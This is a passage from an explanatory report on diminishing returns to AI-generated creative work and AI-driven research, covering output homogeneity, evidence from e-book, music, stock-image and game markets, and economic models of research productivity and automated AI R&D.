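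Separate sessions probably did worst because a model writing a long list can avoid what is already on it, while each new session starts from the same most likely idea. Most people use AI in separate sessions, but they also describe their own circumstances, which may work like the personas. The ideas they get could therefore be more varied than the bottom row suggests.

In Azad and Baten's tests, giving newer models a mixture of personas also increased variety in eight of nine cases, and raised ρ for GPT-5.4's slogans from 0.18 to 0.93.

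Some of these gains may be more in wording than in ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, one embedding measure of variety more than tripled. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. They also didn't test whether the answers were still good.

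### People and programs that search further

Youngblood and colleagues argue that most of these experiments leave out how culture works, because they pool answers from people who never see one another's work. In one experiment they describe, participants spent many rounds choosing a neighbor's story and rewriting it. AI-only groups started with the most varied stories, but their stories grew more alike, and mixed groups of people and AI overtook them in variety. The models threw away most of each story they received, while people kept the characters and plot threads going.

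People can also choose among a machine's outputs. Teams in the AI Song Contest generated large amounts of music, and nearly all worked on separate parts of a song and then combined the parts themselves. But choosing helps cover new ground only if people pick unusual material, and Artbreeder's users drifted toward a few recurring themes.

Another approach is to build a program that searches for unusual combinations. The *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), by Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, uses two small language models trained on concepts from a large collection of art. One estimates how well a set of concepts would fit together in a single artwork, and the other estimates how likely one artist is to use them all. The program favors sets that fit together but few artists would have used. An image generator then turns them into pictures.

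In 5,000 comparisons, people rated the program's pictures about as original as pictures based on concepts chosen by art students. They found its pictures more harmonious than GPT-4o's, but its lead in originality could be due to chance. The difference in repetition was clearer. GPT-4o reused 59% of its concepts from one run to another, far more than the program or the students did.

Artiles and colleagues also ran each method for 200 rounds. When GPT-4o could use any concept, it had nearly stopped covering new ground by round 25, while their program continued to cover new ground until about round 100. Choosing concepts at random covered almost as much ground, but people rated those pictures as less original and less harmonious.

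### Where the crowding matters

If machines concentrate their output in one popular part of a field, they fill that part sooner but take longer to fill the whole field. In the field of 10 billion places, suppose that 99% of the machine's million works a day land at random among the million most popular places, and the other 1% land elsewhere without repeats. The machine would fill nearly all the popular places within a week, but filling the others would take more than 2,700 years instead of 27. An audience that dislikes near-copies would soon have trouble finding anything fresh in its favorite styles, even though 99.99% of the field lay outside them.

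The similarity of machine outputs also weakens the argument that each new work makes more new works possible, because later writers can get little from the thousandth river metaphor that they couldn't get from the first.

It strengthens the case that new works add little when attention is scarce, since a work that closely resembles others takes most of its audience from them. Azad and Baten estimate the cost to someone who uses the same model as X other people as

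cost = γ(1 − e^(−XΔ))

where γ (gamma) is the value of being distinctive and Δ (delta) is how much more alike the model's works are than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ was 0.33. If a distinctive slogan is worth $100, one other user costs its maker $28 and ten cost $96. With the mixture of personalities, Δ falls to 0.03 and ten other users cost $26. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula treats extra similarity as the chance of a harmful clash, which nobody has measured. It also ignores the overlap between human slogans, which would grow with the market too.

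Making more works adds fewer real chances of a surprise hit when many of them are near-duplicates. But works on similar subjects can differ in quality, and the best of GPT-4's product ideas did very well even though the set was narrow. Models are most likely to miss hits that are unlike what they usually produce. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

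Hoel has the most reason to worry about crowding when a machine keeps returning to familiar styles, because it then makes many more close imitations of works people already love than a machine with more varied output would.

Much of this depends on defaults that developers can change. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies can add instructions or reword requests without any action from users. Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models for variety as well, so that variety doesn't depend on users choosing the right settings. Users have little reason to ask for variety themselves if they want one good answer and never see what other people got.

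Better defaults would do more to spread works across the rest of the field than to keep the popular part from filling up. If only half of the machine's works went to the million popular places, they would still fill nearly all of those places within two weeks. Filling the rest of the field would take about 55 years.

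## What machine-made books, music and pictures have done to their markets

By late 2025, about 300,000 new English-language e-books were appearing on Amazon every month, roughly three times as many as in 2022. Reimers and Waldfogel tracked the increase and found AI text in more than half of the new books from 2025. If cheap production devalues creative work, Amazon's bookstore should be one of the first places where the effect appears.

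### What readers gained from AI books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the May version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. They measured readership by the number of ratings a book received, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month.

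In eight smaller categories, AI books released in 2023 had 89% fewer ratings than other books. Much of this gap exists because new and less successful authors were the most likely to use AI. The AI books had only 35% fewer ratings than books the same authors wrote without AI. Both gaps shrank over the next two years.

The extra books improved the middle of the market more than the top. In categories where releases grew fastest, each month's top 200 books were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked books were more popular. If AI had only given authors more attempts of the same quality, as the random long tail theory assumes, the top 200 should have become more popular too.

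Reimers and Waldfogel then calculated readers' consumer surplus from each year's new books, with and without those containing AI text. AI books raised the surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Under other assumptions about how closely books compete, the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. The calculation leaves out older books, and readers who already have plenty of those would gain less from new ones.

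These estimates have fallen sharply. In January 2026, before using AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel thought that surplus could eventually rise by 25% to 50%. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), NBER's summary of the study it published, put the gain at about 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak. That estimate compared all books from before language models with all books since. The gain came entirely from the larger number of books, because surplus would have dropped by 13% if the number had stayed the same while average quality fell.

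The May version identified the AI books and removed them from the calculation, which gave the 7% figure. The latest version's abstract describes surplus as rising "modestly," without giving a figure or explaining the change. The new title also refers to the "usage" of books instead of their "quality," which is more accurate because a count of ratings shows how many people read a book, not how good it is.

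### Less money for each book

Authors can be worse off even if readers benefit. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, such as romances and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram and matched each book to daily sales figures from a major publisher.

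Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in one book in five. These books earned 11.3% of the sample's revenue up to 90 days after release. Their share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

The number of titles that sold at least one copy was 19.2 times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but their total revenue was only 8.9 times as high, so average revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

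This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it had few titles at first and accumulated older ones over time. Suppose 100 new books come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn a total of $10,000. Three years later, 1,300 books earn $22,000, so the average has fallen from $100 to about $17, although no author is any worse off.

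Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books' revenue through their first 90 days on sale, including any advance orders, which avoids this problem. Average revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genre groups, and in seven of the eight among books with no AI text. Poorly selling AI books therefore can't be the only reason the averages fell.

The exception was the group of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, in which books with no AI text earned 35% more. AI reached this group last and had spread least there, which suggests that AI caused the losses elsewhere. But this is only one group, and a craze for fantasy would have had the same effect. Bestseller rankings point the same way but are harder to interpret. In the genres and months with the fewest AI books, books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the sample, compared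 with 63% where AI books were most common. Some of that difference arose because books with no AI text also made up less of the catalog where AI books were most common.

Amazon's listings may be partly responsible, according to *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026). In it, Chakrabarty says a little-known author's book might no longer appear among related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms. Books with no AI text also had a smaller lead over AI books in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar book, so a weak book can win readers more easily.

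The top-earning AI books also had more language in common with existing books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for expressions of at least five words, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water," that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These expressions made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 38% in the 50 top-earning books with no AI text, and 19% in a set of novels recognized by literary prizes. The overlap doesn't prove that any book was copied from another, and it is also common in bestsellers by human authors. But it suggests that the most successful AI books offer readers more of what they already like, so they probably draw much of their audience from similar books.

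### How both book studies can be right

Suppose readers spend $1,000 on 100 new books. Fifty AI books then appear, and readers like the wider choice enough to spend $1,100, including $250 on the AI books. Readers are better off, but the original 100 books now earn $850, or 15% less. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the readers' gain, and Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue per book.

The two studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled every category on Amazon, including travel guides and computer manuals, where AI is most common. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only fiction and left out titles with almost no sales. That helps explain why they found substantial AI text in only a fifth of their books. They also used full texts, so they could detect AI in a book whose author wrote the first chapter and had AI write the rest, which a preview would miss.

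Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before language models have released more books since 2023, while their output of books without AI has held steady. These authors may be working harder for the same money. If each book earns 20% less, an author has to release 25% more books to keep the same income. Neither study measures the annual income of authors who avoid AI.

Neither study had a bookstore without AI to compare with Amazon. Reimers and Waldfogel assume that people would have written the same books if AI had never arrived, which is plausible because human output has been steady. Chakrabarty and colleagues can't rule out other reasons why new novels earned less in 2025 than in 2023. Other researchers can't check their sales data because the publisher doesn't allow its release.

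### Music that few people play

Deezer receives many AI tracks, but they attract few listeners. Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on the busiest days. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the fraud rate is still that high, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

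Deezer says it pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. An artist who would otherwise earn $10,000 from a shared royalty pool would therefore lose about $15 to $45 to AI tracks. If Deezer paid for those streams too, the loss would be $100 to $300.

However, these figures don't show what listeners would choose for themselves. Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, so people will rarely come across one unless they search for it or follow a link. Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to fraud.

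Some evidence comes from services that may not hide AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. They could easily be wrong, since 97% of people in an earlier Deezer survey couldn't tell AI songs from a human one.

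But many people can have at least one AI track in their playlists even if such tracks are rare. If everyone's playlists held 500 tracks and only one track in 600 was AI-made, 57% of people would have at least one. The result shows that AI music has reached many listeners without their knowing it, but it is weak evidence of how much of their listening time AI music takes up. In the same survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, and Deezer plans to let them do so in searches before the end of 2026.

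### Pictures, with a comparison group

The best evidence that AI itself changed a market comes from a website that sells stock images to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022, the site began accepting AI images in some categories but continued to ban them in others because of legal concerns about pictures containing brand names. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared how the two sets of categories changed afterwards. Anything that affected the whole site equally, such as a recession, should not distort this comparison.

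| Monthly measure | Change due to AI |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | Up 88% |
| Sellers of images made without AI | Down about 23% |
| New images | Up 78% |
| Image sales | Up 39% |
| Variety of images | Up 28% to 35% |
| Quality of new images, judged by predicted sales | Up about 2% |

Total sales rose, so AI images did more than take buyers from existing ones. Because all images cost the same throughout, buyers must have been responding to the pictures themselves, not to lower prices. But sales of images made without AI fell substantially. The number of new images also grew twice as fast as sales, so each image became less likely to sell.

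AI pictures can resemble one another and still differ from the photographs already on sale, which may help explain why variety increased even though AI models often produce similar pictures. Many sellers also wrote their own prompts, and the site's staff reviewed every submission and tried to keep out redundant ones. A site that accepted everything might have gained less variety.

Small, specialized categories changed the most, and in some of them almost all new images came from AI. Categories showing people kept more of their human sellers. Anyone selling a picture of a person needs a release from that person, which may be harder to get when AI made the likeness.

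Sellers can work in several categories, which weakens the comparison. If photographers moved to the categories where AI images were banned, the gap between the two sets would grow even if nobody gave up photography, and the study would overstate how much human work the site lost.

Reimers and Waldfogel cite a study of the art-sharing site Pixiv that found that established artists in the anime and manga styles produced less after image generators arrived. Novelists didn't cut back in this way. Novels may differ from stock images because readers often follow an author from book to book, while a journalist who needs a picture of someone filling up a car has little reason to care who took it. That explanation fits Pixiv less well, because artists there have followers too.

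### Games designed by people and by AI

Labels on the image site didn't stop customers from buying AI pictures. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested labels directly in *Creative destruction* by setting up a small market for computer games. They recruited 296 people, who each designed three games by instructing an AI coding program. Designers started each game from a basic black-and-white one, such as a game resembling Tetris, and had three rounds to improve it, playing the latest version between rounds. For comparison, a language model wrote a single paragraph of instructions for the same coding program, with no chance to test or revise the game.

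The same people then said how much they would pay to play a finished game for at least a minute instead of the basic version, and a random draw decided whether they had to pay. On average, they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for other people's.

Conlon and Schwardmann also recruited 180 people who worked in creative industries, 51 of them in video games. A new group of 549 customers rated these professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's, including for creativity.

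Telling customers whether AI had designed a game made no measurable difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. In many other experiments, people have given lower ratings to work labeled as AI-made. These customers had their own money at stake, which may be why the label didn't affect them.

This experiment is less discouraging for human artists than it first appears. An AI wrote the code for every game, so the experiment compared human ideas with machine ideas but included no handmade games. The AI's games all came from one model with one set of instructions, but each customer put a value on no more than four games and would hardly have noticed if the AI's were repetitive. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves doubt that the results extend to superstar markets such as music and books.

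About 81% of the designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and 88% at least moderately enjoyed making them. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs predicted that their games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more.

Partway through the experiment, two-thirds of the amateurs watched the AI design a game. Their later games were more fun, creative and polished, although customers weren't willing to pay significantly more for them. The designers' pride fell by 0.14 standard deviations, a small drop that could be due to chance, and their enjoyment didn't change significantly. The effect was much milder than in the experiment with illustrators, many of whom settled for a worse picture when AI helped them.

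If AI took over the design of such games, customers would get slightly better ones, but people would lose work they enjoyed. Sales figures would reflect the customers' gain but not that loss.

### When the volume itself is a cost

More choice can also make shopping harder. Reimers and Waldfogel's formula for consumer surplus leaves this out because it gives every additional book a value of at least zero, so their calculation was bound to find that AI books helped readers. If sorting through three times as many new books took away more than about 7% of readers' surplus in 2025, readers were worse off overall.

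*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* adds this cost to a model of a market. A buyer's gain from a work is

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is the work's quality, θ (theta) is how much the buyer cares about quality, and p is the price. D is the amount of AI content on the market, β (beta) is how much the clutter bothers buyers, and η (eta) sets the scale. The last term doesn't depend on which work the buyer chooses, so the clutter makes even people who never buy anything made with AI worse off.

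Suppose a reader values a novel at $10 and pays $6, gaining $4. If 9 units of AI content then arrive and η is 1, the logarithm is ln 10, or about 2.3. With β at 1, the clutter reduces her gain by $2.30, to $1.70. With β at 2, it reduces her gain by $4.60, which is more than her original gain, so she stops buying novels. The author loses a sale that no other book gains, whereas in business stealing another book would gain it.

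The harm grows logarithmically with clutter, so each tenfold increase in clutter adds the same amount of harm. Most of the harm therefore comes early, and an already crowded market gets worse only slowly.

In the model's simulations, more AI content kept raising total welfare when β was 0.5 but sharply reduced it when β was 2.5 or more. Those values are assumptions, and none of the studies of books, music or pictures estimated β. On the image site, total sales rose after AI images arrived, so clutter can't have driven away more purchases than the new images attracted. But the site had staff to screen submissions, while Amazon's readers mostly have to screen books themselves.

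The model also predicts that AI will hollow out the middle of a market. It assumes a limit on the quality of AI work, so the most skilled people carry on without AI, while others use it or quit. This partly fits the evidence from books, where authors with more past success were less likely to use AI. It doesn't fit the game experiment, in which the AI beat professionals as well as amateurs, so the limit may be higher than some skilled people can reach.

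The paper recommends a tax on the volume of AI content. Rogelberg describes a cruder rule at Amazon, which limits self-published authors to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 books a year. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention one author who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names, which is less than a fifth of the limit.

### Who gained and who lost

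| Market | Buyers | Sellers using AI | Sellers not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-books | Small gain, before counting time spent searching | Most sold little, but a few earned a lot | Less revenue per book in most of the genres studied |
| Music on Deezer | Little change | Few genuine listeners | Very small loss if Deezer catches the fake plays |
| Stock images | More variety and slightly better images | Many new sellers, with each image less likely to sell | Fewer sales, and many sellers left |
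| Experimental games | Slightly better games from AI alone | Lower offers than for games the AI designed alone | Not tested |

A few people have made a lot of money from AI books. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, eight books with substantial AI text, all published under the top-selling author name, brought in $1.7 million within a year, before Amazon took its share. One AI book sold 80,431 copies. The romance novelist with 21 pen names sold about 50,000 copies in all, or fewer than 250 per book.

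Most authors didn't publish faster after they started using AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names, and only 311 released more books per month in the year after their first book with substantial AI text. Many of the others never released another.

The image site itself probably gained, since it attracted more sellers and sold more pictures. Goldberg and Lam warn that the site could eventually suffer if too many photographers leave, because image generators are trained on pictures that people have made.

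## What diminishing returns mean for research done by AI

People may enjoy a picture less after seeing hundreds like it, but an allergy drug works just as well after chemists have found ten others, and a theorem doesn't become less useful with repeated use. Hoel's worry about imitations therefore hardly applies to research. Business stealing is still a concern, since an eleventh allergy drug may take nearly all its patients from the first ten and help them only slightly more.

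Depletion may be a bigger problem in research than in art. Karnofsky thinks ideas get harder to find in both, because people find the easiest ones first. But a story that feels stale to people who know an earlier version can still feel fresh to a new audience, while a fact only needs to be discovered once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two copies of a paper describing an algorithm are worth no more than one.

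Research results also make other results possible, perhaps more freely than artworks make other artworks possible. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky notes that scientists can often build on one another's ideas without paying, whereas novelists who borrow someone else's characters have little hope of selling the book. But somebody still has to test the possibilities, as in Weitzman's model of combinations.

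Readers and reviewers have limited time in research too. If a field's reviewers can check 200 papers a month and AI raises monthly submissions from 200 to 2,000, nine out of ten will go unchecked. The field could still gain from having more papers to choose from if reviewers can tell which ones deserve their time. People also have to decide which theorems are worth knowing, even when software can check the proofs.

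### How much effort a discovery takes

Economists describe depletion with an idea production function, an equation linking research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries. A common version is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of knowledge, S is research effort and α (alpha) is a constant. If λ (lambda) is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effort.

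To keep knowledge A growing at the same rate, effort has to rise in proportion to A^(β/λ). If β/λ is 3, each doubling of knowledge requires 2³ = 8 times as much effort. After three doublings, knowledge is 8 times its original level and the effort required is 512 times its original level.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this in several fields. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The table gives figures from the 2017 version of their study, in which they treat λ as 1. The last column follows from β.

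| Field | Period | Research productivity | β | Effort needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Fell by a factor of 18 | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy | Since the 1930s | Fell by a factor of 41 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | Fell by a factor of 12 | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | Fell by a factor of 3.8 | 3.7 | 13 times |
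| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | Rose by about two-thirds | −0.9 | About half |

The crop figures include research on protecting plants from pests and weeds. If only seed research is counted, productivity fell for cotton too, and it fell by a factor of 52 for corn.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. In 1985, each trial publication on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure had fallen to just over one. The figure had risen in the decade before 1985, so ideas can get easier to find for a while. Publications are a rough measure of effort. If researchers had started running many smaller trials, their productivity would seem to fall even if they worked no harder.

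Inventive people can still move to new fields, as Dickerson pointed out. The forum post *To what extent have ideas and scientific discoveries gotten harder to find?* argues that physics is finished for practical purposes, while machine learning keeps producing exciting discoveries, though some commenters disagreed about physics. But research productivity fell by a factor of 41 across the whole US economy, which includes the new industries, so moving to new fields does not seem to have been enough to keep it steady. That figure is less reliable than the ones for single fields, because an economy's productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research.

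### What counts as one idea

Bloom and colleagues count a given percentage improvement as one idea, however large the total already is. Alston and Pardey (2022) object to this in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*. They would object much less if the study's title asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve, and Bloom and colleagues concede that such a title would be more accurate.

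Clancy uses cooks to illustrate the problem in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, in his newsletter What's New Under the Sun. If they invent one recipe a year, their collection grows by 10% a year when they have ten recipes and by 1% when they have 100, even though recipes haven't become any harder to invent. This is the case where β is 1 in the formula.

When β is below 1, as it is for chips, each researcher adds more in absolute terms than before. If transistor counts grew 35% a year, as Bloom and colleagues assume, chips in 2014 had about 3 million times as many transistors as in 1971, and each researcher added well over 100,000 times as many a year. Chip ideas therefore became harder to find if an idea means a doubling of the transistor count, but easier if it means one added transistor.

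The evidence from corn doesn't depend on this choice. Yields roughly doubled while research productivity fell by a factor of 12, so each researcher added only about a sixth as many bushels per acre as before. Breeders also work on other goals, such as drought tolerance, that matter little to yields in a good year. But Clancy calculates that these other goals could explain the whole decline only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95%, which he finds hard to believe.

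### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk argued that papers and patents have become less disruptive, meaning that they displace earlier work less often. They used the CD index, which they also describe in an earlier version, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021). A paper's score is

CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

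Here i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of the works in its bibliography, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only works in its bibliography. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older works, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

If scientists published more and another ten papers cited only the older works, the score would halve to 0.2, even though the new paper would be just as original. Park, Leahey and Funk adjusted the index for this effect in two ways and still found a decline.

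Their adjustments don't help with papers whose bibliographies are missing from the database. For those papers, j and k are both zero, so a single later citation gives them the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) examined about 22 million papers and 3 million patents and found that such records, which became rarer over time, caused the reported decline. Accounting for them eliminated the decline in papers and reduced it in patents.

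A small share of bad records can create a trend. Suppose ordinary papers always average 0.02 and papers with missing bibliographies score 1. If the share with missing bibliographies falls from 10% to 1%, the overall average drops by about three-quarters, from 0.118 to 0.030, even though the science hasn't changed.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding. It adjusts for papers that list no references and still finds that papers from 1969 score about 0.013 lower than those from the mid-1940s. That difference is small compared with the effect of listing no references, which raises a paper's score by 0.69. The index also measures citation patterns, not the effort behind a discovery or its usefulness. A better cancer drug that builds closely on an older one could score low. The studies of research productivity are therefore better evidence about depletion.

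### When AI supplies the effort

So far, growth in research effort has come from people. AI could change this most in research on AI itself, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers.

If AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to A, which now stands for the quality of AI software, the idea production function becomes

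growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the earlier example β/λ was 3, so r is one-third. Each doubling of A then supplies twice the effort when eight times is needed, and if λ is 1 the growth rate drops to a quarter.

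AI so far does only part of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the latest estimate of r. Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grew at a rate of about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The table compares this with the main earlier estimates, by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill, as Tadepalli reports them. The last column assumes that λ is 1, r stays constant and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for AI training efficiency.

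| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 3 months |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 7 days |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5 weeks |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7 weeks |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 16 months |

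All but one of the ranges for r include 1, so they don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. Even modest differences in r lead to very different futures.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three kinds of AI gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. However, a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, which is odd if they duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

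In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call their data flawed. They measured research effort by counting papers in each field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. They also warn that economists designed the formula for economies growing by a few percent a year, not for a research workforce that grows many times larger within a few years.

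Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on larger computers, in which case the estimates of r are too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

Tadepalli also argues that efficiency alone isn't enough. A million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may never match one excellent researcher, so AI must also become capable of more kinds of research tasks. Otherwise the tasks that only people can do will limit the pace of research. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency and the range of tasks both improved fast enough for lasting acceleration in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the inputs are so uncertain. Efficiency improved more slowly than the range of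 tasks in 80% of cases, which fits the fear of depletion. People working on AI have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

### Computers, experiments and time

The formula for AI-run research leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024, to learn how easily labs can replace one with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, computing eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

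When Whitfill and Wu looked at total computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, their estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments. Better software doesn't help either, because it makes experiments and the training of the biggest models cheaper in the same proportion, so labs build bigger models and the experiments have to grow with them.

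The researchers probably can't resolve this disagreement with their 27 yearly observations. They also had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case, in which AI labor can partly replace computing. They estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so adding only labor would give roughly a third of the usual benefit. That cuts r to about a third of its value, and even their highest estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

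Limited computing power can still allow a large gain in the speed of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that, under one set of assumptions, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

Time is another constraint. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one improvement before designing the next. Unless AI can coordinate growing numbers of researchers well enough to largely overcome this constraint, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Similar thinking among researchers is a related problem. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, and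 copies of an AI model currently have much more in common than Einstein and Bohr did.

The formula predicts that when r is above 1, progress becomes infinitely fast at some date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time between one generation of AI and the next shrinks toward zero. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. If that didn't change, progress could still speed up, because each generation could improve by more than the last, but it would never become infinitely fast.

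### A short burst or a long run

People who emphasize depletion expect AI to use up the easier discoveries sooner, after which progress would slow. But gains could continue for a long time if AI adds research effort faster than ideas become scarce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the evidence supports this possibility. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of its researchers considered limits on data, computing and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

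Even under the more pessimistic view, progress could surge temporarily. Suppose AI labor makes software progress 30 times as fast overnight, but limited computing then keeps research input from increasing further. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07 and λ at 1, software would become about 38 times as efficient in seven months, a gain that would take about two years at the recent pace. By then progress would have slowed to its original speed, and it would keep slowing.

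In a field where β is 3 and knowledge grows by 1.5% a year, the same jump in research input would speed up growth for longer but increase knowledge by less. Knowledge would roughly triple in 21 years before growth fell back to 1.5%. Without the jump, tripling it would take about 75 years and a constantly growing number of researchers.

Chan and colleagues say the acceleration must eventually end, with r falling below 1, because software can't improve beyond physical limits. They don't know how far away those limits are.

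Most other sciences lack the direct feedback that AI research has, since a better variety of corn doesn't let computers run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress can still spread between fields, and that higher incomes can pay for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads to infinite growth within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that a related threshold, 13% of tasks, depends on the assumption that work only people can do never delays the rest.

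If AI keeps adding effort to a field from outside, the field's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If effort doubled every year, with a λ of 1 and the β of 4.5 estimated for corn, corn yields would double every four and a half years. They previously took roughly half a century to double. To keep up the new pace, plant breeders would need new varieties that raised yields by about 17% every year, although field-testing a variety takes a growing season.

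## What AI-driven research has found so far, and what limits it

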